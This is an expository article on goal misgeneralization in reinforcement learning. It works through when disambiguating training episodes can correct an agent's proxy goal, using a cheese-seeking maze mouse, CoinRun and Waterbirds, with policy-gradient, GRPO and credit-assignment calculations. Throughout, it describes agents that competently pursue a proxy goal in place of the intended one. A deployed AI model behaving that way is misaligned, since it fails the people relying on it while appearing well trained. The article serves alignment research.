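# How much a disambiguating episode teaches when rewards are sparse and credit is uncertain

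## What a disambiguating episode is, and the comparison with a minority-group example

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, the action changes the surroundings, and the agent may then receive a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The rewards of an episode add up to its return, usually with a discount that makes a late reward count for slightly less than an early one. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

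The agent isn't told what the reward is for in this procedure. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and two quite different goals can call for the same behaviour in almost every training episode. The true goal is the one the reward is for. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in most training episodes but diverges from the true goal in others. An agent that has learned the proxy looks well trained until it meets a situation where the two goals diverge, and there it pursues the wrong one just as skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which is called goal misgeneralization. One agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end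 of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and competently went to the right-hand end.

Even when most of training is ambiguous, a few episodes may put the agent in situations where following the proxy can reduce its reward. These are called disambiguating episodes. In supervised learning, each training example comes with its correct answer, and a few examples that break a misleading pattern can help correct it. Whether we can judge how much disambiguating episodes teach by counting them, as we might count such examples, depends on how the reward is turned into a change in the policy.

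### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar maze, with the cheese usually in the top left, and gives definitions that make the idea of a disambiguating episode precise.

The maze is a grid of 13 by 13 cells, some of which are walls. A mouse starts in an open cell and can try to move up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. There is no other reward, and the episode ends after 128 steps if the mouse hasn't reached the cheese. A reward that comes this rarely is called a sparse reward. The agent's input shows the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so a lack of information can't explain why a mouse walks past the cheese. The true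 goal here is "go to the cheese", and the proxy is "go to the top-left corner".

A particular layout of walls, mouse and cheese is a level, and an agent can play many episodes in the same level. The definitions sort levels. Write θ for a level, π for a policy, and V_true(π; θ) and V_proxy(π; θ) for the expected return of that policy in that level when the true goal or the proxy goal does the scoring. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

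argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_true(π; θ)

With the cheese in the corner this holds, since the shortest way to the one is the shortest way to the other. Such a level can never provide a training signal against a policy that pursues the proxy optimally. A level is possibly C-distinguishing, for some constant C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable true return:

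argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊄ {π : V_true(π; θ) ≥ max V_true − C}

The word "possibly" matters because the definition requires only that *some* proxy-optimal policy does badly, and a level usually has many proxy-optimal policies. Suppose the cheese is ten moves from the mouse and the corner lies in another direction. One policy takes the mouse to the corner by the shortest route and leaves it there until time runs out, for a true return of 0. Another takes it to the corner just as fast and then, since no proxy reward remains, lets it roam until it finds the cheese on move 40. Both policies are optimal under the proxy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best possible true return in this level is about 0.91, and the roaming mouse gets about 0.68. The first policy therefore falls short by 0.91 and the second by only 0.24, so the level counts as 0.5-distinguishing only because of the first.

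If walls cut the corner off completely, no policy can earn any proxy reward, so every policy is trivially optimal for the proxy, including those that go straight to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also class this level as distinguishing, provided the mouse can reach the cheese, because some policies that are optimal for the proxy avoid the cheese.

The classification therefore depends only on the maze and the pair of goals. It doesn't determine what the agent being trained will do in that maze, or whether it will lose reward as a result. A disambiguating episode is an episode in a level that distinguishes the two goals. A disambiguating reward event occurs when the agent receives a reward, or misses an expected one, because it followed one goal rather than the other. An episode can be disambiguating without containing a disambiguating reward event.

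Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the probability that a training level is distinguishing, and β for the same probability after deployment, which is larger. The worrying case is α near zero and β near one. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that performs perfectly when the cheese is in the corner and earns nothing otherwise has an average return at most α below the best possible. At α = 0.001, that is a tenth of a percentage point, which an imperfect training process may well fail to recover. The researchers generated "distinguishing" levels by turning each cell into a wall with probability 25% and placing the cheese and the mouse in random open cells. In some of these mazes the mouse cannot reach the cheese, and in a few the cheese lands in the corner, so, as they note, the effective α is slightly lower.

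### Birds on the wrong background

The supervised counterpart that researchers use most often is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a network can classify most training images correctly from the background alone. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it usually predicts the label but does not determine it.

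The training set has 4,795 images. *ExMap* (2024) and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), two later papers that use the dataset, give the same breakdown:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The counts add up to the original total, and the 56 waterbirds on land match the smallest group that Sagawa and colleagues reported. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on training without group labels, names the two mismatched combinations as the minority groups. Together they contain 240 images, or 5% of the data. Each of these images is a minority-group example, meaning a labelled example in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

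Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained to minimise its average error classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the minority ones, so even a labelled counterexample does not guarantee that a network learns the right feature.

In the maze, the cheese corresponds to the bird and the corner to the background, so a maze with the cheese away from the corner corresponds to a duck in a bamboo forest. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset by its majority fraction, the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The minority share is one minus that fraction, and α seems to play the same role. Langosco and colleagues noted that goal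 misgeneralization resembles a classifier's use of unreliable features. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the true goal is reliably rewarded in distinguishing levels, and point out that work on spurious correlations makes a matching assumption.

A training run of a million episodes with α at 1% would contain ten thousand disambiguating episodes, compared with 240 minority images in all of Waterbirds. The analogy is reassuring to the extent that an episode teaches as much as a labelled image.

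### From a reward to a change in the policy

A classifier trained on a minority image receives the correct answer, "waterbird", for the decision it has to make. The usual training rule changes the network's weights to make that answer more probable, whatever the network would have predicted. The more confidently wrong the network was, the larger the change.

An agent in a maze gets no such answer. A common family of training rules, policy gradients, works from the actions that the agent happened to take. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the rule in this form:

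g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, meaning the maze and the mouse's position in it, and aₜ is the action the agent took there. ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the network's weights to make that action more likely in that state. The advantage, A, determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The sum runs over every action in the episode, and E is the average over many episodes.

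The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual performance from the same state. It is defined as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from s before the agent chooses an action. During training, the algorithm can only estimate these quantities. The simplest estimate of the advantage is the return that followed the action minus a baseline, which is a prediction of the return from that state. If a second learned model makes this prediction, it is called the critic.

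Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to one, so Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0, and any number that depends only on the state cancels out. The baseline does change how much individual updates vary and which episodes the policy learns from.

A toy calculation shows both effects, and how much an episode's effect can differ from a label's. Suppose the reward in a disambiguating maze depends only on which way the mouse turns at one junction. It earns 1 for turning towards the cheese and 0 for turning towards the corner. The mouse has mostly learned the proxy, so it turns towards the cheese with probability p = 0.05. A single adjustable number z controls that probability through the standard formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The table shows how much each kind of episode pushes z towards the cheese, for a critic whose prediction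 is accurate (0.05) and for one that still predicts the high return of ordinary mazes (0.90).

| What the mouse does | How often | Push, critic predicts 0.05 | Push, critic predicts 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns towards the cheese | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.095 |
| Turns towards the corner | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.045 |
| Average over episodes | | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

A label reading "turn towards the cheese" would push z by 0.95 every time, while an episode pushes it by a twentieth of that on average. In general, the label's push is 1 − p and the episode's average push is p(1 − p)Δ, where Δ is the average reward for pursuing the true goal minus the average reward for pursuing the proxy in the same situation. The episode's average push is therefore pΔ times the label's, so it comes close to the label's only when the agent already tends to pursue the true goal and Δ is large.

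The average update is the same under both critics, but it comes from different episodes. Under the accurate critic, 95% of it comes from the rare episodes in which the mouse happens to find the cheese, and each of the other nineteen in twenty contributes very little. Under the critic with the inflated prediction, 90% comes from the failures, because the reward falls well short of the prediction each time the mouse misses the cheese. Under both critics, how much the agent learns depends on more than the number of disambiguating episodes.

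### Four things that have to happen

The junction calculation overstates how much an episode teaches, because it includes only one decision. A real episode in this maze can run to 128 actions, each with its own term in the sum, but it has only one reward, which comes at the end. Schulman and colleagues observe that the policy-gradient estimate gets noisier as episodes lengthen, because the effect of any one action mixes with the effects of the actions before and after it. Working out which actions caused a reward is called credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues stress that the feedback itself helps little with this, because it often arrives late and carries hardly any information about its causes.

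A labelled image comes with its answer already tied to the decision it concerns, but four things have to happen before a disambiguating episode can teach the true goal.

1. A reward difference has to appear. If walls keep the mouse from the cheese, both goals earn nothing and the episode has no bearing on the choice between them.

2. The difference has to be large enough to matter. A mouse that visits the corner and then finds the cheese loses a little to the discount, where a mouse that stays in the corner loses everything.

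3. The difference has to survive the noise from other actions. A wrong turn early on, or a lucky one near the end, also changes the return, and can hide the cost of heading for the corner.

4. The right action has to get the credit. The useful lesson concerns the junction where the way to the cheese and the way to the corner part, and an update that spreads the blame over every step of the walk mostly changes behaviour that had nothing to do with the choice of goal.

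## Whether the episode yields a reward difference, and how large

At the junction, the label's push and the average episode's push both follow from how z controls the choice. If π is the probability that the policy takes the true-goal branch (p in the earlier table), a small change in z changes π by π(1 − π) times as much.

With a label, training raises log π, and the slope of log π with respect to z is π(1 − π)/π = 1 − π. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the general form for language models, in which the gradient on the model's raw scores is its predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct answer and 0 everywhere else. Each label therefore raises the correct answer's score in proportion to one minus that answer's current probability.

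With a reward, training raises the expected reward instead. If the two branches earn r_true and r_proxy on average, the expected reward is

J = π · r_true + (1 − π) · r_proxy

and its slope with respect to z is π(1 − π)(r_true − r_proxy), or π(1 − π)Δ. At the same learning rate, an average episode therefore pushes πΔ times as hard as a label.

Suppose π = 0.05 as before, but a mouse that heads for the corner now runs into the cheese by accident 20% of the time, so Δ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The ratio is 0.04, so 100 disambiguating episodes push as hard as 4 labels.

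The ratio rises as the agent takes the true-goal branch more often:

| π | Label's push | Episode's average push (Δ = 0.8) | Episodes per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 125 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.038 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.128 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.072 | 1.4 |

The 25-to-1 rate therefore applies only at the start. If we add up the average pushes in small steps, moving from π = 0.05 to π = 0.5 takes about 8 times as many episodes as labels, and moving from π = 0.01 to π = 0.5 takes about 24 times as many.

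The π in this ratio also appears outside two-way choices. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it for any model that earns 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. If the model succeeds with probability p, reward training follows ∇p, while label training follows ∇ log p = ∇p / p. The paper also tests the difference on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training the same kind of network either on the labels or on a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The network trained on labels improved steadily. The one trained on rewards, using a basic policy gradient with a standard baseline, made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of guesses per image. This is a very direct comparison of labels and rewards, though a network choosing among many classes starts with a far smaller π than a mouse at a junction.

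However, a larger update doesn't always teach the model more. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor of 1/π by rewriting label training as a policy gradient, and they regard it as a defect. When the model gives the labelled answer a very low probability, the update becomes very large, and the model may fit that one example without learning anything general. They cancelled the factor by multiplying each label's loss by π. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then gained an average of 15.66 points over its starting score on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 2.09 for ordinary label training. The network that memorised every minority image in Waterbirds is a similar case. πΔ compares the sizes of the updates from the two kinds of feedback, so a minority label that produces an update 25 times as large may still teach less than 25 times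 as much.

### When the agent never tries the other branch

As π approaches zero, the average push also approaches zero, but the push is spread unevenly across episodes. At π = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that the mouse never turns towards the cheese in a thousand disambiguating episodes. In that case, every episode returns zero unless the mouse finds the cheese by accident.

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) encountered this difficulty in language models. They chained grade-school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 3.57% of the five-problem chains before training. Training on five-problem chains alone did not improve its performance on long chains, which the researchers attributed to a lack of useful signal. When they started with single problems and lengthened the chains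 in stages, the success rate on five-problem chains reached 9.82%. The experiment had no proxy goal, so it bears only on the rarity of success.

It is less clear what the stages would be for a mouse that prefers the corner. Placing the cheese a few cells from the corner would make the mouse more likely to find it, but a mouse heading for the corner would also find it by accident more often, so Δ would shrink.

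### Accidental success

An accident rate of 20% only lowers Δ from 1 to 0.8, but it can mean that most rewards follow the wrong turn. Out of 100 disambiguating episodes at π = 0.05, the mouse turns towards the cheese in 5 and earns the reward each time. It turns towards the corner in the other 95 and still earns the reward in 19 of them, so 19 of the 24 rewards follow the wrong turn.

With a critic that accurately predicts the average return of 0.24, the pushes on z are:

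| What happens | Episodes in 100 | Push towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Turns towards the cheese, earns the reward | 5 | +0.722 |
| Turns towards the corner, earns nothing | 76 | +0.012 |
| Turns towards the corner, earns the reward by accident | 19 | −0.038 |

The average is still +0.038, in the right direction, but almost a fifth of the episodes strengthen the proxy. The average depends heavily on the few direct successes, so a short run without one can easily strengthen the proxy overall.

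If the mouse's usual route to the corner runs over the cheese, the mouse collects the full reward by accident every time it follows that route. The maze still counts as distinguishing, but the mouse loses no reward by taking its usual route. Similarly, in CoinRun, an agent running to the right-hand end can hit a displaced coin on its way.

Δ can also shrink because the agent is bad at pursuing the true goal. A mouse that has practised only the trip to the corner may get lost half the time when it heads for cheese elsewhere. With the same accident rate, Δ falls to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and a label becomes worth 67 episodes. So Δ depends on the agent's skill as well as the maze, and it may grow as the agent learns to navigate.

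### Comparing several attempts at one task

Many current methods for training language models look for a contrast directly, by having the model attempt the same task several times. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which works without a critic. The model makes G attempts at one problem, a checker scores them, and the advantage of attempt i is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

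If every attempt gets the same score, every numerator is zero and the reward produces no update, as *BV-Blend* (2026) proves. This is true whether the attempts all succeeded or all failed.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G scores agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With 8 attempts and a 5% success rate, this probability is 66%, so only about 34% of groups contain a contrast. They also apply the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model's success rates over 64 attempts at each problem. The table gives the share of groups with a contrast in both cases.

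| Attempts per group | Task with 5% success | Big-Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 41% |
| 8 | 34% | 56% |
| 16 | 56% | 68% |
| 32 | 81% | 77% |
| 64 | 96% | 83% |

Larger groups help when success is rare but possible, but not when the model always fails or always succeeds, as it did on 11.2% of the Big-Math problems.

Accidental successes can make scores differ even when every mouse chose the same goal. Suppose eight mice enter the same disambiguating maze, each with a 5% chance of turning towards the cheese and a 20% chance of finding it by accident otherwise. Their scores differ in 89% of groups, compared with 34% without accidents. But in 66% of groups all eight mice turn towards the corner, and in most of those (55% of all groups) some find the cheese by accident and others don't. Because all eight made the same choice at the junction and their advantages add up to zero, their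 pushes on z cancel exactly. The group still produces an update, but it concerns something other than the choice of goal. A difference in scores is therefore necessary for learning the true goal under this method, but it isn't sufficient.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several proposed remedies for groups whose scores agree. DAPO discards such groups and samples new ones. GRESO tries to predict which problems will produce them and skip those problems. RL-ZVP constructs an advantage from the model's uncertainty about each word, so that these groups still contribute. Discarding groups saves computation, but *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages from the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. With 8 attempts at a 5% success rate, for instance, the average success rate in the remaining groups is about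 15%, which makes a success look less exceptional than it was.

Keeping the groups also has a drawback. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The reward contributed nothing, and the updates came mainly from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the model already favours a proxy at the start, training on such problems can only keep it near that point.

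### What a critic adds

A critic can produce an update even when every attempt fails, because its prediction is based on many other episodes. If it still predicts the 0.90 reward of ordinary mazes, eight mice that all fail each get an advantage of −0.90, whereas GRPO would give them zero. A missing expected reward can therefore be a disambiguating reward event even with no successful attempt for comparison.

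This makes the turn towards the corner less likely, but it doesn't show the mouse what to do instead. That hardly matters at a junction with only two branches, because the cheese gains whatever the corner loses. Suppose a third branch leads to a dead end, and the policy gives the corner 90%, the dead end 8% and the cheese 2%. One failure in the corner lowers the corner's raw score by 0.09 and raises the dead end's by 0.072 and the cheese's by 0.018. The dead end gains four times as much as the cheese because it was already more likely, so the mouse may have to try the dead end before it gets to the cheese. Later failures in the dead end lower its score again, and on average the effects of failures cancel except for the contrast with the rare visits to the cheese.

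The surprise also fades, because the critic learns from these episodes. If it comes to recognise mazes in which the mouse usually fails, it will predict a low return there. Further failures then produce small advantages, and most of the policy update again has to come from the rare successes.

### Small differences

In many disambiguating episodes, following the proxy only delays the agent, as when the mouse visits the corner before it finds the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward after 500 steps is worth 0.606 and one after 520 steps is worth 0.594, a difference of about 0.012. At π = 0.05, the ratio πΔ is 0.0006, so it takes about 1,700 episodes to match one label.

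A harsher discount doesn't necessarily increase the reward difference. With discount factor γ, delaying a reward at step T by k steps reduces its discounted value by γᵀ(1 − γᵏ). Lowering γ to 0.99 makes the 20-step detour reduce that value by 18% instead of 2%, but a reward that late is then worth only 0.0066 even without the detour, so the difference falls to 0.0012. Without a discount or time limit, the detour doesn't reduce the reward at all.

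A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why the size of the reward difference matters as much as the share of episodes that yield one. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the share of distinguishing levels is β. Because real training is imperfect, they assume only that it finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

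The proof constructs the policy. In every distinguishing level, choose behaviour that is optimal for the proxy and falls more than C short on the true goal. The definition guarantees that such behaviour exists. In all other levels, choose any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy, which is then optimal for the true goal as well. The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, so if s is its average shortfall in the distinguishing training levels, its loss over the whole of training is

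(1 − α) · 0 + α · s = αs

Since s can't exceed 1, the loss is at most α, and so at most ε.

That last step assumes the worst case, a complete failure in every distinguishing level. Using the actual shortfall s instead gives the condition αs ≤ ε, which is easier to satisfy. If 10% of the training levels are distinguishing but the proxy falls short by only 0.012 in each, the total loss is 0.0012. The loss would be the same if only 0.12% of levels were distinguishing and the proxy failed completely in each. By this measure, the first training set provides no more evidence against the proxy, even though it has more than eighty times as many disambiguating episodes. The average policy gradient has the same structure, since the push towards the true goal per training episode is α · π(1 − π)Δ.

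A small shortfall in training can still lead to a large harm in deployment, because the size of the shortfall can change as well as how often it occurs. For example, the cheese might be a short detour from the corner in every training level but on the far side of the maze in deployment. The theorem allows for this because its bound on the training loss depends only on the shortfall in training levels.

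A better objection is that the theorem only establishes a possibility. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave aside which near-optimal policies training tends to find. Gradient training doesn't pick a policy at random, and even a tiny push towards the cheese might prevail if training continued long enough.

How long that takes depends on how far apart the rewards are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained against a learned scoring model. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. This variance is taken over the model's own outputs and averaged over the training inputs. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even if the scoring model ranks every pair of outputs correctly, because it may give likely outputs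 nearly equal scores. At the junction, with a fixed reward for each branch, the variance is π(1 − π)Δ². It is small if the agent rarely takes one of the branches or if their rewards are almost equal, and if both are true, the effects multiply. Reducing Δ from 1 to 0.012 cuts the variance by a factor of about 7,000 and raises the lower bound on the time by a factor of about 19.

Their bound uses an average over all inputs, so it doesn't show what happens to a rare maze among many ordinary ones. For a single input, *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of the reward on that input is small. It adds that Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't fix this, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and inputs with a larger spread of rewards still dominate that gradient.

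### Dividing by the spread

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which seems to resolve much of this. If one of eight attempts succeeds, with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If instead the one direct mouse earns 0.606 and the seven that visited the corner first earn 0.594, the advantages are the same. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the reward difference Δ, so the size of Δ doesn't affect the update.

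Several papers describe this effect, often as a fault. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that with two attempts, the division removes the size of the reward difference and keeps only its sign. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that pairs of attempts with total rewards (0, 1) and (0, 2) get identical advantages. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) raises the same problem with the scores {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}, and reports faster improvement without the division when scores are graded rather than pass-or-fail. But the effect is useful to someone hoping to correct a proxy goal with small reward differences.

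The division also compensates partly for a small π. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* expresses each training rule as a weight on ∇p. A plain policy gradient has weight 1, GRPO with large groups has 1/√(p(1 − p)), and a label has 1/p. The paper's own method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With T attempts it has weight (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p, which approaches the label's weight as T grows. For a success rate of 5% and rewards of 1 and 0, eight attempts give roughly these values, after applying Bay and Yearick's correction for GRPO's small groups:

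| Training rule | Average push per episode, relative to a label |
|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.05 |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 0.12 |
| MaxRL, 8 attempts | 0.34 |
| Label | 1 |

MaxRL's 0.34 is exactly the probability that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds. Reweighting can make full use of a success the agent finds by chance, but it can't produce one.

Such weights mattered in experiments. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 tasks, each with a single adjustable number like the z of the junction. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while the same rule without the division had raised it to 0.88. In the MaxRL paper, a small network learned to navigate a million mazes, after some supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed. RLOO, a rule that compares attempts without rescaling them, did worse with 128 attempts per maze than MaxRL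 did with 4.

The division enlarges a small difference only when the rewards in the group otherwise vary little. Suppose that of the eight mice, four get lost and earn nothing, three visit the corner before finding the cheese and earn 0.594, and one goes straight to the cheese and earns 0.606. The standard deviation is now about 0.30, nearly all of it due to the mice that got lost. The direct mouse gets an advantage of 1.03, and the three that visited the corner each get 0.99. The gap has fallen from 3.02 to 0.04, so the update strengthens the detour almost as much as the direct route. An agent can get lost in many ways during a long episode, so this kind of group is probably more typical.

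Even when nothing else in a group seems to vary, dividing by the standard deviation can give a meaningless difference as large an advantage as a meaningful one. If seven mice took 520 steps and one took 500 because of a lucky turn near the end, the lucky mouse gets the same advantage of 2.65. *Part I* (2025), an experimental comparison of training choices for language models, found that dividing by a very small standard deviation amplifies updates excessively, and that training was more stable without the division when the rewards were tightly clustered.

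Agents in mazes and games often train without such groups. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO, a policy-gradient method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PPO implementations commonly normalise advantages over a whole batch or part of one. The spread then comes mostly from ordinary episodes. If it is 0.3, dividing by it turns a difference of 0.012 in a rare disambiguating maze into 0.04, however uniform the results in that maze are.

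A similar problem arises when a designer adds several rewards together before normalising. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that the components with the highest variance can then dominate the advantage, whatever their weights. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results. In their tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, this consistently did better than normalising the sum, whereas dropping the division did not. Normalising separately would keep a large reward for reaching the cheese from dominating a small reward for avoiding the corner, but a designer who could write a separate reward for avoiding the corner would already know what the proxy was.

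## How one final reward is spread over many actions

Even when a disambiguating maze produces a large reward difference, the mouse gets only one reward, at the end of its walk. Training has to use that reward to update the policy for every action along the way, and the simplest policy gradient methods apply the same number to all of them.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, write the update from one episode as a product:

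g = R · (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)

R is the final reward, T is the number of actions, and uₜ is ∇ log π for the action at step t. With a baseline, the advantage replaces R. Training then reinforces all T actions if the episode went better than expected and discourages them all if it went worse. GRPO works this way too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn. The dozens of correct actions that follow get the same penalty as the mistake.

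The update is still correct on average. If an action has no influence on the reward, its uₜ varies independently of R. The average of uₜ is zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so the average of R · uₜ is also zero. The action gets undeserved credit in some episodes and undeserved blame in others, and these cancel over many episodes. For an action that does influence the reward, the average equals its true contribution to the gradient.

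Within a single episode, the uₜ have not yet cancelled. Their sum behaves like a random walk, as Li and colleagues point out, so its variance grows with the number of steps. When rewards arrive during the episode, an algorithm can ignore the rewards that came before each action when assigning credit to that action. A single reward at the end comes after every action, so the algorithm can't ignore it for any of them.

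### One decision among a hundred actions

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and at each step the mouse picks one of two options with equal probability. A single number in its network controls all 100 choices, and raising it makes the first option more likely at every step. In suitable units, uₜ is +1 when the mouse picks the first option and −1 when it picks the second. Only one of the choices matters. Picking the first option at that step leads to an advantage of +1, and picking the second leads to −1.

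The update to the shared number is the advantage times the sum of the 100 directions. For the decisive choice, the product is (+1)(+1) or (−1)(−1), which is 1 either way. For each of the other 99 choices, it is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the advantage was. So

update = 1 + (sum of 99 random signs)

The signal is 1. The noise averages zero but has a variance of 99, so its typical size is about 10. A single episode moves the shared number in the right direction 50% of the time, leaves it unchanged 8% of the time, and moves it in the wrong direction 42% of the time.

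Averaging over N episodes divides the variance by N. After about 99 episodes, the noise shrinks to the size of the signal, and the average update has about an 84% chance of pointing the right way. If an episode consisted only of the decisive action, its update would always be exactly 1, so one episode would be enough. A label on the decisive action would work equally well, even in a 100-step episode, because it leaves the other 99 actions out of the update.

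If 1% of training episodes are disambiguating, the agent needs about 10,000 episodes to see 99 of them. The ordinary episodes also add noise, unless the agent performs so consistently in them that their advantages are close to zero. Suppose they are also 100 steps long, and the agent fails one in ten for reasons unrelated to the shared number. The ordinary episodes then contribute about nine times as much noise as the disambiguating ones, so training needs about 99,000 episodes, including about 990 disambiguating ones, for the signal to match the noise.

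### When the decisive action has its own parameters

The example assumes that all 100 choices depend on the same number. If each choice has its own number instead, the number for the decisive choice gets an update of 1 in every episode, with no noise. One episode then moves that number in the right direction as reliably as a label would. The 99 random signs move the other 99 numbers, which have no effect on the reward. Over the whole gradient, the squared signal is still 1 and the variance is still 99, so a noisy gradient doesn't by itself show that the decisive choice is hard to learn.

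A real network lies somewhere in between, because its weights affect behaviour in many situations, but not equally. Suppose an update for any of the 99 other actions moves the decisive choice a tenth as far as an update for the decisive action. Each of the 99 then adds 0.01 to the noise variance instead of 1, for a total of 0.99, and the number of episodes needed falls from 99 to about one.

Some sharing of parameters between junctions is useful, though, because it lets the mouse use in one maze what it learned in another. A mouse with separate parameters for every junction would learn quickly at each one but have to start again in the next maze.

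*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound on this noise. If the final reward lies between 0 and 1, and the squared length of uₜ averages at most C at every step, then the variance of the gradient from one episode is at most CT. Relative to the squared length of the average gradient, ‖g‖², the variance is at most CT/‖g‖² − 1. The same argument works for advantages between −1 and 1. With C = 1, T = 100 and ‖g‖ = 1, the bound on the relative variance is 99, which matches the example.

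This is an upper limit, so the actual noise can be much lower. The limit grows in proportion to length only if the signal ‖g‖ doesn't weaken as episodes get longer. In the simple control tasks that Wei and colleagues measured, ‖g‖² grew with length.

### How noise grows with the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, had earlier derived how noise grows as an algorithm looks further ahead for the consequences of each action. They define a horizon length h through the discount factor, γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), so that h = 1 means no looking ahead at all. Their Proposition 1 gives the approximate covariance matrix of the policy gradient, which records how much the gradient varies in each parameter and how those variations go together:

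Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise that remains even if every reward is credited to the action that earned it, and Π measures the noise from imperfect credit assignment. Neither matrix depends on h. At h = 1 the bracket is zero, so only Σ is left. The bracket is 0.5 at h = 2, about 14 at h = 16, and about 254 at h = 256. For long horizons, doubling h roughly doubles the second term.

The proof assumes that each state is drawn at random, independently of the previous state and action, and that episodes never end. An action therefore affects only its immediate reward. The discounted sum of later rewards has a variance of (γ² + γ⁴ + …) times the variance of one reward, and substituting the definition of γ turns this into ¼(h + 1/h − 2) times that variance. Π includes the factor of ¼ and the variance of a single reward.

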